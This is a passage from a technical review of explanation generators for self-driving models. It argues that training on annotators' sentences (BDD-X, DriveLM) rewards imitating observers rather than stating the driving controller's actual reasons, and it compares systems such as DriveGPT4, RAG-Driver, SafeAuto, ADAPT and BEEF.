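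Zadeh and colleagues' count is well below the original paper's 26,000, most likely because they started from a processed version of BDD-X that the RAG-Driver team had also used. RAG-Driver has 16,803 question-and-answer items for training and 2,123 for testing, so Zadeh and colleagues may have used most of the training items. Counts of the full dataset also vary. Malla and colleagues give 26,534 captions, Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues 26,228, and *ADAPT* (2023) about 29,000.

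Zadeh and colleagues defined 32 driving situations in six groups, which cover traffic rules, other road users, navigation, hazards, special zones and stops, and weather or poor visibility. Two OpenAI language models read each explanation, reasoned step by step and chose one situation. If they disagreed, a third model also chose, and its choice was final. The models received only the text, not the video.

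To check the labels, two human experts independently sorted about a tenth of the explanations. Where the experts agreed, the models' label matched theirs in 91.45 percent of cases, the accuracy Zadeh and colleagues report in their abstract. Where the experts disagreed and later settled on a joint label, the models' label appears to have matched it in only 60.22 percent of cases. The models' labels also matched one expert's much more often (90.37 percent) than the other's (79.88 percent). These figures imply that the experts independently chose the same situation for at most 87 percent of the explanations they sorted.

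A large share of the explanations concern adjusting to nearby vehicles, obeying traffic signals or keeping to the speed limit, while few concern roundabouts or unusual traffic layouts. The label "speed limit adherence" is misleading because the category also includes driving at a speed that suits the road, whether or not the explanation mentions a limit. The category's most distinctive words include "clear", "road", "street" and "driving", so workers probably often wrote reasons like "because the street is clear" rather than legal ones.

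Zadeh and colleagues compared vocabulary by looking for words that are unusually frequent in one situation compared with all the others. These include "light", "red" and "green" in explanations about signals, and "crossing" and "crosswalk" in explanations about pedestrians. They conclude that people choose their words systematically to suit the situation. This is partly circular, because the models had assigned the situations based on the same words. An explanation that mentions a red light is assigned to traffic signals, so "red" is bound to be frequent there.

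Most explanations follow one of a few grammatical patterns, typically the car, a verb, sometimes a place or direction, and a cause. Zadeh and colleagues infer that people share a small set of sentence patterns, and suggest that self-driving cars could generate explanations from templates. But joining the contents of BDD-X's two text boxes produces "the car stops because" almost automatically, so the pattern may come as much from the annotation form as from how people naturally explain driving.

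### What observers leave out

Observers mention some things that a camera cannot record directly, including the driver's route. "Turn" occurs 3,333 times in the reasons in BDD-X, and *X-Blocks* has a category for lane changes that prepare for a turn or an exit. But when a driver changes lanes for an exit that the car reaches only after the recording ends, observers have little evidence of the reason.

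*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) describes a study that avoided this problem by telling participants the car's destination before they answered questions. The 54 participants watched short animated traffic scenes and explained what a blue car did. One question asked why the car took these actions rather than others "to reach its goal", which is hard to answer without knowing the goal. Kim and colleagues do not mention telling the BDD-X workers where the car was going.

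The researchers also designed some of the animated scenes, such as slowing for a sharp bend or overtaking a slow car, to prompt explanations about comfort or saving time. BDD-X workers could infer such motives too, but the common phrases give little information about them. "Because the road is clear" explains why a driver could keep going or speed up, but not why one driver chooses 30 miles an hour on that road and another chooses 40.

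The reasons mention things a driver feels mainly when they are also visible. "Bump" and "pothole" are distinctive words in explanations about rough surfaces, as are "rain" and "snow" in those about weather. If a driver brakes gently because the tires have just slipped, an annotator might write "because there is snow on the road", which is close to the truth. If the brakes feel soft, there may be no sign of it in the picture.

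There is less evidence on habit and mood. None of the 30 most frequent words in BDD-X's reasons names a habit, a feeling or a preference, but rarer words might. None of the 32 situations in *X-Blocks* is about being tired, late or used to driving a certain way, but Zadeh and colleagues drew up the list from earlier research and dashcam footage, so workers may still have given such reasons. Research outside driving gives some grounds to expect a gap. According to *Actor-observer asymmetries in explanations of behavior* (2007), many studies have shown that people explain their own behavior fundamentally differently from other people's, though exactly how the explanations differ has remained uncertain.

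At least a few BDD-X annotators seem to have admitted that they could not tell why the driver acted. The words "unknown", "reason" and "unclear" stand out in two rare *X-Blocks* categories, one for road users whose intentions are hard to predict and one for confusing signals or signs. *X-Blocks* has no category for an observer who doesn't know the reason, so the models may have put sentences like "for an unknown reason" in these two because nothing fitted better. The clips these sentences describe would be a good place to look for causes that only the driver knew.

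## What training on these texts rewards

An explanation generator learns from the workers' sentences one word at a time. It receives a clip and the beginning of the sentence that a worker wrote for it, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then raises the probability of the word the worker used. Mallick, Geiger and Kelava (2026), in *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning*, trained captioning models on BDD-X in this way and write out the objective. Expressed as a loss, which training makes as small as possible, it is

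−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) + …]

Here y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the words of the human sentence, x is the video and any other input, such as the car's speed, and p is the probability the model assigns. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the human sentence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A word with probability 1 adds nothing, a word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a word with probability 0.01 adds 4.61.

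Kim and colleagues and *RAG-Driver* use the same sentence loss in different notation. It is calculated from the worker's words, the input and the model's probabilities, and doesn't take into account whatever made the controller brake. Kim and colleagues add it to the controller's own loss and a term that aligns the visual attention of the controller and the explanation generator, but the sentence loss itself only measures how far the model's predictions are from what the worker typed.

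### What the loss is smallest for

Different workers write different sentences about similar clips, so no model can predict every sentence with certainty. Let p(y | x) now be the share of workers who would write sentence y about input x, and q(y | x) the probability the model gives to that sentence. The average loss is then

Σ p(y | x) log [1 / q(y | x)] = Σ p(y | x) log [1 / p(y | x)] + Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

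The first sum on the right measures how much the annotators' explanations vary, which the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of what annotators write about such inputs.

With limited data and capacity, a real model only approaches this minimum. Mallick and colleagues report that one of their models, after its first pass through the data, behaved as if it only had to choose between two classes. It learned the most frequent outputs first and picked up detail only in the last few passes. The loss encourages this order because learning a common sentence reduces the average loss more than learning a rare one.

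The sentence loss does not measure whether an explanation gives the controller's actual reason for braking. Suppose an engineer replaces a controller that responds only to the light with one that responds only to the car ahead. Both brake in the recorded red-light scene, so even a generator that receives the controller's output gets the same input as before. The worker's sentence is also the same, so every term of the sentence loss is unchanged, although the true explanation of the braking is different.

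### The red-light scene in numbers

Suppose that workers who watch clips of this kind write "the light is red" in 80 percent of cases and "the car ahead stopped" in 20 percent, and that the controller responds only to the car ahead. A generator that copies the workers' split has an average loss of

0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats

where 0.22 and 1.61 are the negative logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2. A truthful generator, which gives the car ahead with probability 0.99 and the light with 0.01, has

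0.8 × 4.61 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 3.69 nats

The table adds two more generators for comparison.

| Generator | Probability of "the light is red" | Probability of "the car ahead stopped" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies the workers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| nearly always names the light | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| nearly always names the car, truthfully | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.69 |

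The truthful generator has the highest loss, well above that of a generator that picks at random. Its loss increases as it becomes more confident in the truth, rising to 5.53 nats at a probability of 0.999. Training would therefore push a generator that started out truthful away from the truth.

The generator that copies the workers gives the true reason in a fifth of clips if it samples its sentences at random. But it would give that reason equally often with any other controller, so a passenger learns nothing about the controller from it. If the generator always outputs its most probable sentence, it never gives the true reason.

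The percentages are invented, and the truthful generator's loss is large only because the workers favored the wrong cause. If 80 percent of them had named the car, the truthful generator's loss would be only 0.93. A generator that copied the workers' split would still have a lower loss, 0.50, even though one in five of its sentences would be false.

### When imitation and truth coincide

Imitating annotators produces true explanations when, in each clip, the controller responds to the same thing that annotators name. Suppose that in the 20 percent of clips where workers named the car, the light had already turned green but the queue had not yet moved, so the video shows which reason applies. Suppose also that the controller brakes for the car in those clips and for the light in the others. A generator that gives the applicable reason with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 nats, while one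 that assigns the two reasons the same 80/20 probabilities in every clip has a loss of 0.50 nats. The loss therefore favors the generator that uses the details of the scene, and its explanations are true of the controller.

This favorable case is probably common for causes of braking that often occur alone in the recordings. But the loss does not depend on whether it holds. The generator's loss would still be 0.01 nats if its controller responded only to cars.

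Researchers can also make the explanations that models imitate more accurate by generating them from information about how the driving decisions were made. In the simulated part of DriveLM, a rule-based program called PDM-Lite drives the car, and Sima and colleagues generate the questions and answers from scene data and the rules the program triggered. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses this approach to train a vision-language-action model. Its rule-based planner returns a path and a record of the constraints, candidate paths, safety checks and scores behind it, and software turns that record into the reasoning text.

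Such text is true of the planner by construction, unlike an observer's rationale, because no annotator has to guess why the planner acted. The only remaining mismatch is between the planner and the network trained on the text. The network imitates the planner's paths and reasons, but it may reproduce a path from cues the planner never used. If the planner stops for a red light and the network has learned to stop behind other cars, the planner's reason is false when the network repeats it.

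### Whose action the sentence explains

In BDD-X, the generated sentence usually explains a human driver's braking rather than the controller's, because the clips in both the training and test sets show people driving. When a researcher asks a model why the car slowed down, the model's own controller, if it has one, played no part in the slowing. The model's answer is a guess about the driver's reason, as the annotator's explanation was.

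Some systems explain driving actions they did not produce. In *H-MBA*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a video model and trained it on BDD-X and DRAMA. For BDD-X, the model takes eight frames and a question about what the car does and why, and answers in text. It neither receives nor predicts speed or steering data. Its reasons scored a CIDEr of 94.9 on the full test set. Mallick and colleagues' best model, which also has no controller, scored 105.9, up from 3.9 before training on BDD-X. Its score appears to cover action and reason together, so it is not directly comparable with scores for reasons alone.

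These results are in the same range as those of systems that also predict how to drive. A model can therefore score well on BDD-X without making any driving decisions of its own to explain.

### DriveGPT4

*DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to train a large language model to produce driving signals and explanations together. The system takes eight frames from a front camera and a question whose text includes the car's current speed and the length of the clip. It answers questions about what the vehicle is doing, why, and what its speed and turning angle will be in the next frame. It is trained to match the BDD-X worker's description of the action, the worker's reason and the recorded signals. The signals are also written as text, so the same language model produces all the answers.

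In one published example, the car is moving at 2.15 meters per second at the end of a 2.1-second clip. DriveGPT4's output describes the car as slowing to a stop "since the light ahead became red". It then predicts a speed of 2.09 meters per second, 0.06 lower, and a turning angle of zero. The human driver did the slowing during the clip. DriveGPT4's own contribution to the driving is the predicted speed and turning angle, which the "why" question doesn't cover.

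ChatGPT wrote 40,000 of its 56,000 driving samples without seeing the video, using the workers' sentences, the recorded signals and a list of objects that a detector had found. The other 16,000 are BDD-X questions and answers. When a worker explained a right turn with "as the road is clear to turn", ChatGPT added that the driver pays attention to their surroundings, although its input had no information about the driver's attention.

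For testing, Xu and colleagues removed BDD-X samples whose control signals and written reasons were inconsistent. The test groups they list total 1,809 clips, compared with 2,123 in the original split. This filter makes the worker's sentence agree better with what the human driver did, but it cannot make it agree with a model's reasons, because the model had not yet produced anything.

In the July 2024 version of the paper, DriveGPT4 has a CIDEr of 98.7 for its reasons and 256.0 for its action descriptions. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) credit DriveGPT4 with having "provided natural-language rationales for decisions", though on BDD-X clips the decisions are mostly the filmed driver's.

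### RAG-Driver and retrieved reasons

RAG-Driver receives eight frames and the filmed car's recorded speed, acceleration, course and curvature at seven earlier moments. It searches the BDD-X training set for the two most similar drives and places them before the question, along with the sentences workers wrote about them. It then produces the action, the reason, and the next speed and course, in that order.

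*RAG-Driver* trains its search to place two drives close together if workers described and justified them in similar words, which worked better than comparing the videos alone. Two scenes with different causes for braking can therefore end up close together if workers gave the same reason for both. In the paper's sample query, the retrieved drive comes with the reason "Because traffic has stopped in front", and the expected answer for the new clip is the same sentence.

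The retrieved examples changed the explanations much more than the speed predictions, which include all the braking. They raised the CIDEr score for reasons from 58.9 to 109.1, but the error in predicted speed barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.69 meters per second. The error in predicted course did improve, falling from 5.61 to 4.48 degrees.

*RAG-Driver* says its system provides "faithful introspective explanation" because the examples show text and control signals side by side. Its experiments measure how closely the texts match human sentences and how closely the signals match the recording. Neither measurement can support the claim, because both compare the model's output with what people wrote or did.

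The model's CIDEr score for reasons fell from 109.1 to 17.1 on 58 question-answer pairs from London, where a professional driving instructor had narrated the drives. This suggests that the model had adapted closely to the BDD-X workers' sentences. Some of the drop must come from unfamiliar streets and driving on the left, however, and the test does not show how much came from the change in narrator.

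### Newer systems

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses BDD-X and DriveLM. For BDD-X, it keeps RAG-Driver's inputs and order of answers. Like RAG-Driver, it trains the search for similar drives on the similarity of human texts. It predicts the recorded speed and course better than RAG-Driver does, and its action descriptions match the workers' much better, with a CIDEr of 337.4 against 260.8. Its reasons match the workers' less well than RAG-Driver's do, with a CIDEr of 96.0.

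| System | Input besides video | Driving output | CIDEr for reasons, BDD-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveGPT4 (2023, revised 2024) | current speed, clip length | next speed and turning angle | 98.7 (filtered test set) |
| RAG-Driver (2024) | recorded signals, two retrieved drives | next speed and course | 109.1 |
| SafeAuto (2025) | recorded signals, two retrieved drives | next speed and course | 96.0 |
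| H-MBA (2025) | none | none | 94.9 |

SafeAuto and H-MBA have nearly the same score, although only SafeAuto predicts any driving signals. Small differences in the table mean little because the test sets and preparation vary. For example, the RAG-Driver and SafeAuto papers both list DriveGPT4 at 102.7. According to Chen and colleagues, that figure comes from 500 randomly sampled cases. These seem to be easier than the full set, since H-MBA scores 108.8 on them.

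SafeAuto also contains a case in which the cause of an action is known. A separate checker compares the language model's proposed action with traffic rules, such as not accelerating at a solid red light. If they conflict, the checker's choice replaces the proposal and the language model answers again. The new action then occurs because the checker replaced the model's proposal. No BDD-X worker wrote an explanation like that, so the model has no example to learn from. It may well give the red light as the reason, which would explain the checker's choice but would not reflect the language model's own proposal to accelerate.

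Training on DriveLM focuses more on the model's own actions, because the model has to predict where the car will go next. DriveLM-Agent, which Sima and colleagues built for the dataset, uses one front image to answer questions about the objects in it, their likely movements and safe actions. It then names a behavior, such as going straight and driving slowly, and turns that into a path. The correct answers still come from the recorded drive and the annotators. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeAuto chose the recorded behavior in 74.6 percent of cases, compared with 61.6 percent for DriveLM-Agent. But SafeAuto also receives the car's positions over the past three seconds. Sima and colleagues deliberately left out such information because it can greatly improve scores on recordings without necessarily improving real driving.

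The training texts are also becoming further removed from the driver. *WorldVLM* (2026) trains on actions and justifications that a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, composed from DriveLM's answers and from driving instructions in another dataset. The model therefore learns to imitate a language model's summary of what annotators wrote about someone else's driving.

### Can a reason given first become the real reason?

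A good reply to this account is that RAG-Driver, SafeAuto and many newer systems produce the reason before the driving signals, so the reason is part of the input for the signals. Manalu and colleagues express this as two steps, in which the model first draws a rationale c from p(c | x), where x is the scene, and then draws a path a from p(a | c, x).

During training, the worker's sentence takes the place of c while the model learns to predict the recorded action. If the sentence helps with that prediction, training rewards the model for using it. At the red light, the model might then produce "because the light is red" because annotators do, and slow down because low speeds followed such sentences in training. The light would then actually cause the braking, by way of the sentence, so the annotators' reason would have become the model's reason without anyone having to inspect the model's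 internals.

For this to be true, the action has to depend on what the sentence means. If the video stays the same, replacing "the light is red" with "the light is green" should make the car more likely to drive on. The sentence also has to depend on what it describes, which here is the traffic light. A generator that produces "the light is red" whenever it sees a stopped car at an intersection doesn't meet this second condition, even if the sentence makes the car brake, because the sentence depends on the stopped car instead of the light.

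The order of the outputs allows such dependence but does not ensure it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns against assuming that a rationale caused a path because the path came after it. The path prediction still has access to the video and, in RAG-Driver and SafeAuto, to the recorded speeds. A car that has been slowing for several frames will probably be slower in the next one, whatever the reason. Where these inputs are enough to predict the path, the sentence adds little, and training is unlikely to make the model rely on it. Manalu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which models trained without written reasoning could still plan well.

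Hindsight in the annotations has the opposite effect. When an annotator's explanation draws on later events, it contains part of the answer the model is being trained to predict, so the model learns to rely on such explanations. When driving, the model has only the explanation it generates, which cannot add information to its input.

DriveLM-Agent's earlier answers seem to affect its decisions, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse. On the street scenes it was trained for, it chose the recorded behavior in 61.5 percent of cases without the earlier answers, 57.5 percent with all of them and 50.4 percent with only the last planning answer. On recordings from another company's cars, it did so in 39.7 percent of cases with all the answers and 35.7 percent without them. These differences do not show that the answers describe what the model responded to in the image.

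Training on text can also improve driving without a particular sentence causing a particular action. When Xu and colleagues added the ChatGPT conversations to DriveGPT4's training, the error in predicted speed fell from 1.69 to 1.30 meters per second. Those conversations are not part of the exchange in which the model predicts speed, so they must have helped by changing the network's parameters.

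Direct tests of newer models have produced conflicting results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that Alpamayo-1.5's rationale had no measurable influence on its path, while *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the same model's reasoning affected its actions.

Researchers can also train for this influence directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a model during training when its path is more probable given its reasoning than given the camera input alone. A variant compares the reasoning with a text that implies a different maneuver. Unlike the sentence loss, this reward depends on the model's own action. It encourages the path to agree with the maneuver in the text, but it does not test the stated cause. "Slow down because the light is red" and "slow down because the car ahead has stopped" can make the same braking equally probable, and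 the sentence loss still favors the one that annotators write more often.

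## Attempts to tie the words to the driving decision

The sentence loss does not require a generator to use anything the controller has computed. Several teams have therefore given the generator the controller's output, attention or internal features. These designs make the words depend on the driving model in some way, but most of the published tests measure how well the words match what observers wrote.

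### Aligned attention

Kim and colleagues start with the controller. At each moment, a convolutional network divides the view into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and describes region i with a list of 64 numbers, xᵢ. An attention layer gives each region a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the rest of the controller works from the weighted sum

y = Σ αᵢ xᵢ

If the region with the traffic light has a weight of 0.9, y consists mostly of that region's features. A recurrent network, which carries some information from one moment to the next, turns y into an acceleration and a change of course.

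Besides the squared errors, the controller's loss has a term λ_c H(α), where H is the entropy of the attention weights α. Entropy is high when attention is spread evenly and zero when one region has all of it, so a larger λ_c concentrates attention on fewer regions. The average error in acceleration rises from 2.29 meters per second squared with λ_c at 0 to 2.68 at 100 and 5.02 at 1,000.

Kim and colleagues train this controller first, then freeze its parameters while the generator learns, so the annotators' sentences cannot change how the controller drives. Because what the controller responds to is already fixed, the generator's explanations can be right or wrong about it.

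The generator is another recurrent network. It receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course along with visual features, and for each word it weighs the moments of the clip differently. Under strong alignment, its visual features are the controller's own weighted sums y, so it sees each region exactly as strongly as the controller did. Under weak alignment, the generator has its own attention weights γᵢ, and training adds the penalty

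λ_a Σ αᵢ log (αᵢ / γᵢ)

summed over all moments. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, now between two attention maps. Suppose the controller puts all its attention on the car ahead, while the generator splits its attention evenly between that car and the traffic light. The penalty is then λ_a × log 2, or 6.9 at the setting λ_a = 10 that Kim and colleagues used. If the generator keeps 90 percent of its attention on the car, the penalty drops to about 1.

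For comparison, they trained a generator without the penalty and called it the rationalization model. It still receives the controller's predicted action, but its attention is unconstrained.

### What the alignment scores show

Kim and colleagues compared the generated reasons with the workers' sentences using CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr. They also had three people rate the reasons for 250 randomly chosen stretches of video, and counted a reason as correct if at least two rated it correct.

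| Alignment | λ_c | CIDEr-D for reasons | Correct according to judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| strong | 0 | 62.24 | – |
| strong | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| weak | 0 | 64.19 | – |
| weak | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The best aligned generator scores 7.5 points higher than the unaligned one. For comparison, Ben-Younes and colleagues found that using the sentence "because the light is red" every time scores 59.50 on the same dataset.

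It is also unclear how much of the 7.5 points comes from alignment. The unaligned generator is reported only with λ_c at 0, where strong alignment adds 0.25 points and weak alignment 2.20. Kim and colleagues do not give the variation between training runs, but when Ben-Younes and colleagues trained two similar generators three times each, the scores had standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.3. The rest of the gain came with controllers whose attention was more concentrated. Concentrated attention may give the generator a clearer target to align with, or those controllers may also have learned features that happen to suit captioning, in which case an unaligned generator would have improved too. Testing an unaligned generator with λ_c at 100 would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

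The human ratings are also too close to rank the generators reliably. With 250 clips, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, and the best and worst generators differ by only 3.6 points. Weak alignment beat no alignment by five clips, 165 to 160. Since the judges rated all the generators on the same clips, a paired comparison could be more sensitive. But even if these two generators got different verdicts on only five clips, all five would favor the same generator by chance one time in 16.

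Both measures also concern the human driver. The judges could check a reason against the video but not against the controller. If the driver braked and the controller predicted a steady speed, the generator scores well only by explaining braking that its controller did not predict. It is hard to tell how often this happened. An average error of 2.68 meters per second squared is about as large as ordinary braking, but Ben-Younes and colleagues report an error of only 0.43 for their own controller on BDD-X.

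Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how closely the generated sentences match observers' explanations, and they regard the improvement as a good sign. This view has some merit, because if the controller's attention had fallen on irrelevant parts of the image, aligning the generator's attention with it should have made the sentences worse. If the gain is real, it suggests that the controller's attention tends to fall where people find reasons, but it does not show that any particular sentence is true of the controller.

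Strong alignment ties the generator most closely to the controller, yet it scored lower than weak alignment on both measures. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important could have been, such as where a stop sign might be, and that this may confuse the generator. If so, the absence of a stop sign could be part of the controller's reason for driving on. A worker watching the clip will rarely mention a sign that isn't there, so a generator that reported this reason would score lower.

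### A place is not a cause

Kim and colleagues warn that the regions their controller attends to may have no causal effect on its behavior. Kim and Canny had already measured this problem in an earlier steering network (*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, 2017). They grouped the attention map into blobs and tested whether each blob affected the network's output. On two driving datasets, 62 and 58 percent of the blobs were spurious. Those percentages may not hold for the BDD-X controller, but the BDD-X generators were aligned with attention maps that had not been filtered for spurious regions, a step Kim and colleagues left for future work.

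A region can also affect the output while getting little attention weight, because the attention layer calculates the weights from the features of all regions. A red light could shift the controller's attention to the car ahead and so contribute to the braking, while its own region gets almost no weight. Kim and colleagues write that areas outside the attended region cannot affect the output, but this is true only of the weighted sum once the weights are given.

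Even filtered attention would identify only a region of the image, not which feature of it the controller uses. A controller that attends to the car ahead may be responding to its distance, its brake lights or its size in the image. If the controller in the red-light scene responds only to that car, a weakly aligned generator can still keep a tenth of its attention on the light with little penalty and use the light's color. A strongly aligned generator can't do that if the controller's attention gives the light no weight, but it can still learn that workers usually write "because the light is red" when a stopped car fills the view at an intersection. Its explanation would then be false even though its attention matched the controller's perfectly.

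The same mechanism can also tie a generator to the annotators instead of a controller. *DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate module to find the objects that DRAMA's annotators had marked as important, then steered the generator's attention toward them. CIDEr rose from 1.54 to 2.15 (not multiplied by 100). The method didn't use a controller's attention, although the module also learned to predict how the recording car reacted. Steering attention toward what people find important evidently helps a generator write what people write. An aligned controller could help in the same way whenever its attention resembles a person's, whether or not the objects it attends to cause its actions.

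The module's top choice was the object the annotators had marked in only 47.0 percent of cases, and its top three choices included that object in 63.2 percent. Yet the captions scored 2.15, almost as well as the 2.16 for a generator that received the annotators' boxes.

### Learning actions and reasons together

In the BDD-OIA experiments, Xu and colleagues tried to improve the driving decision by teaching the network reasons at the same time. An object detector proposes objects, and a selection module picks the ten that seem most likely to affect the action. The network combines their features with features of the whole image, and from this combination predicts both the four actions and the 21 reasons. Its loss is

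L = L_action + λ L_reason

where each part adds up the prediction errors on the workers' ticks. With λ at 0, the network learns only actions. Xu and colleagues also trained it on reasons alone. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the network finds most of the ticked labels and adds few wrong ones.

| Weight of the reasons (λ) | F1 for actions | F1 for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | – |
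| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| reasons only | – | 0.418 |

Training on the reasons improves action prediction. The score rises at every step, and the gain is largest for left turns and lane changes, which have few examples and went from 0.419 to 0.630. Xu and colleagues argue that the reasons directly supply the connection between a red light and slowing down, which a network would have to infer if trained only on the actions.

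Having more labels could produce much the same effect without teaching the network anything about causes. Every reason on the BDD-OIA list belongs to a particular action, so the label "traffic light is green" largely repeats the label for moving forward, while also indicating where to look. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a network on equally detailed labels of what is in the scene, whether or not it affects the action. Xu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

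Learning to predict actions barely improves a network's prediction of reasons. A network trained on both tasks scores 0.422 on reasons, and one trained on reasons alone scores 0.418. The second network makes no driving decision for its reasons to explain, yet it matches the workers' reasons about as well. A high reason score is therefore no evidence that a network's reasons explain its decision, though they might in the jointly trained network.

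In another experiment with a similar result, Xu and colleagues removed the object features and kept only those of the whole image. The action score fell from 0.734 to 0.704, while the reason score fell only from 0.422 to 0.419. The object features helped the network choose an action but made almost no difference to the reasons it gave. Xu and colleagues conclude that explanations benefit mostly from context. Another possibility is that workers' reasons are fairly predictable from the general look of a street, whichever object the network relies on for its action.

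### ADAPT's shared video features

*ADAPT* applies joint training to free text. A video encoder turns up to 32 frames of a BDD-X clip into features, which go to two separate output networks, or heads. The text head writes a description of the action and a reason, and the control head predicts speed and course. Training minimizes the plain sum of the two losses,

L = L_control + L_text

and, unlike in Kim and colleagues' model, both losses also adjust the shared encoder.

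The control head estimates the filmed car's speed and course in the frames that the encoder has just processed, so its task is closer to measuring motion than to deciding how to drive. The text head doesn't receive these estimates, and *ADAPT* notes that each head can run without the other after training. Removing the control head from the trained model would therefore leave every generated sentence unchanged.

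Training with the control head makes the sentences match the workers' reasons more closely, raising the CIDEr score from 89.7 to 102.6. (The paper's text gives the gain as 7.2, but its table implies 12.9.) A model without the head scores 97.2 when its text network receives the recorded control signals as extra input. Speed predictions also improve, with the typical error falling from 3.4 to 2.5 meters per second, while predictions of the car's course stay about the same.

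*ADAPT* attributes the better sentences to features that both tasks help to shape. This is plausible, since a network trained to estimate speed must detect when the car slows down, which helps it pick a suitable reason. But the gain appears only when the control head is trained to predict both speed and course. CIDEr for reasons is 88.0 with speed alone and 88.6 with course alone, both slightly below the model without a control head. If learning about the car's motion helps, learning about its speed alone should help at least a little. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so some of the gain may be chance.

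Another comparison suggests that the additional task need not involve control. A version of *ADAPT* that learned only to write reasons scored 94.4, and learning to describe the action as well raised this to 102.6. Describing an action in words and estimating it in numbers both teach the network what the filmed car did, but not why its own control head gives a particular output.

Human evaluators judged 90.3 percent of ADAPT's reasons correct, compared with 66.0 percent for Kim and colleagues' best model. But ADAPT's evaluators saw the worker's description of the action next to the generated reason, while Kim and colleagues hid the descriptions from their judges. ADAPT's evaluators also had no information about the control head, so the higher figure reflects agreement with the human driver's situation.

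### Fusing the decision with inner layers

Ben-Younes and colleagues connected the generator to more of the driving model than *ADAPT* does. Their system, BEEF, gives the explanation module no images, only what the driving network has computed. In the version for the Honda driving dataset HDD, the module receives the path that the network plans for the next two seconds, as a list of numbers m, and the averaged activity of a middle layer, v. It scores each possible cause i, such as "stop for red light", with

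score(i) = Σ mₚ T(i, p, q) v_q

where the sum runs over all pairs of one number from m and one from v, and T contains weights learned in training. Because the formula multiplies path and perception, the module can learn that a red light in the features counts toward "stop for red light" only if the planned path actually stops.

This lets the module avoid the obvious error of citing a red light when the car drives on. It also improved agreement with HDD's human labels. Mean average precision, out of 100, was 50.96 with the fused inputs, 48.39 with perception alone, and 49.98 with perception plus the turn signal.

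In the red-light scene, though, the formula detects only that the planned path stops and that the driving network's middle layer contains information about a red light. Both can be true of a controller that brakes only for the car ahead. The module would then give "stop for red light" a high score. To learn that this is wrong, it would need examples labeled with the feature the controller used. Ben-Younes and colleagues had only the human drivers' presumed causes, so they assumed that the network shares them.

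On HDD, the explanation loss also helps train the driving network. The driving error ranged from 1.33 to 1.43 depending on how the researchers combined m and v, so learning to explain did affect the driver. BEEF's own method had an error of 1.33, the same as a driver trained without explanations, so the HDD results show no improvement like the better actions in BDD-OIA.

Ben-Younes and colleagues then adapted BEEF to write sentences for BDD-X. The reasons it generates score 97.31 on CIDEr-D. The score falls to 92.08 when the model receives only features from the driving network's last layer, and to 83.46 when it receives only features from an early layer. Their table lists the last-layer version as a rationalization because it uses only what they regard as the decision, yet it beats Kim and colleagues' best introspective model by more than 22 points. Either the last layer still contains much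 of the information about causes, contrary to the idea that causes can't be recovered from a decision, or a generator can match the workers' sentences without that information.

One of their examples closely resembles the red-light scene. The worker's reason for the clip is that the cars in front aren't moving. BEEF's most probable sentence is "because the car in front has stopped". When the researchers added some randomness to the word choice, BEEF also produced "because the light is red" and two sentences about traffic stopped at a red light. They present the samples as consistent with one another but varying in completeness, which is fair as a description of the street. But the clip, and presumably the driving network's features, were the same each time, so access to those features did not determine whether the generator would cite the light or the car. Each short sentence is incomplete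 if the controller responds to both, but if it responds to only one, at least one sentence is false, and BEEF's output doesn't show which.

The researchers also checked by hand 34 of BEEF's explanations for seven random test videos and found that 29 correctly explained the driving. The five failures included mentions of a stop light or green light that wasn't there. Eight of the 34 explanations were "because the road is clear", including one for a clip in which the worker wrote that the car was avoiding another car. Like Kim and colleagues' judges, the researchers compared the explanations with the video.

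### Telling the generator what the car will do

A simpler way to connect the parts is to give the generator the planned path. Yamazaki, Zhang and colleagues at Nissan did this with paths from a commercial driver-assistance device in *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024). They point out that the relevant parts of a scene depend on the plan. When a vehicle has stopped ahead, for example, the gap to it matters if the car is going to stop behind it, but the neighboring lane matters more if the car is going to drive around it.

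In one study, researchers drew the planned path as an image, with color showing speed, and gave it to the generator along with the camera image. The generator's descriptions of actions and reasons both matched the annotators' more closely than those of a generator without the path. Unlike in most work on BDD-X, a machine planned the path, but people still wrote the reasons. So the generator can learn what the planner is about to do, but it learns why from annotators who could not see how the planner made its decisions.

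Generated explanations can get even the car's action wrong. In one published case, the car was slowing because of congestion ahead, but all three generators that had received the planned path wrote that it would accelerate gradually because the vehicle in front was doing so. Yamazaki and colleagues attribute the error to the use of a single camera image, which doesn't show how the vehicle in front is moving.

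### The same information, but not necessarily the same causes

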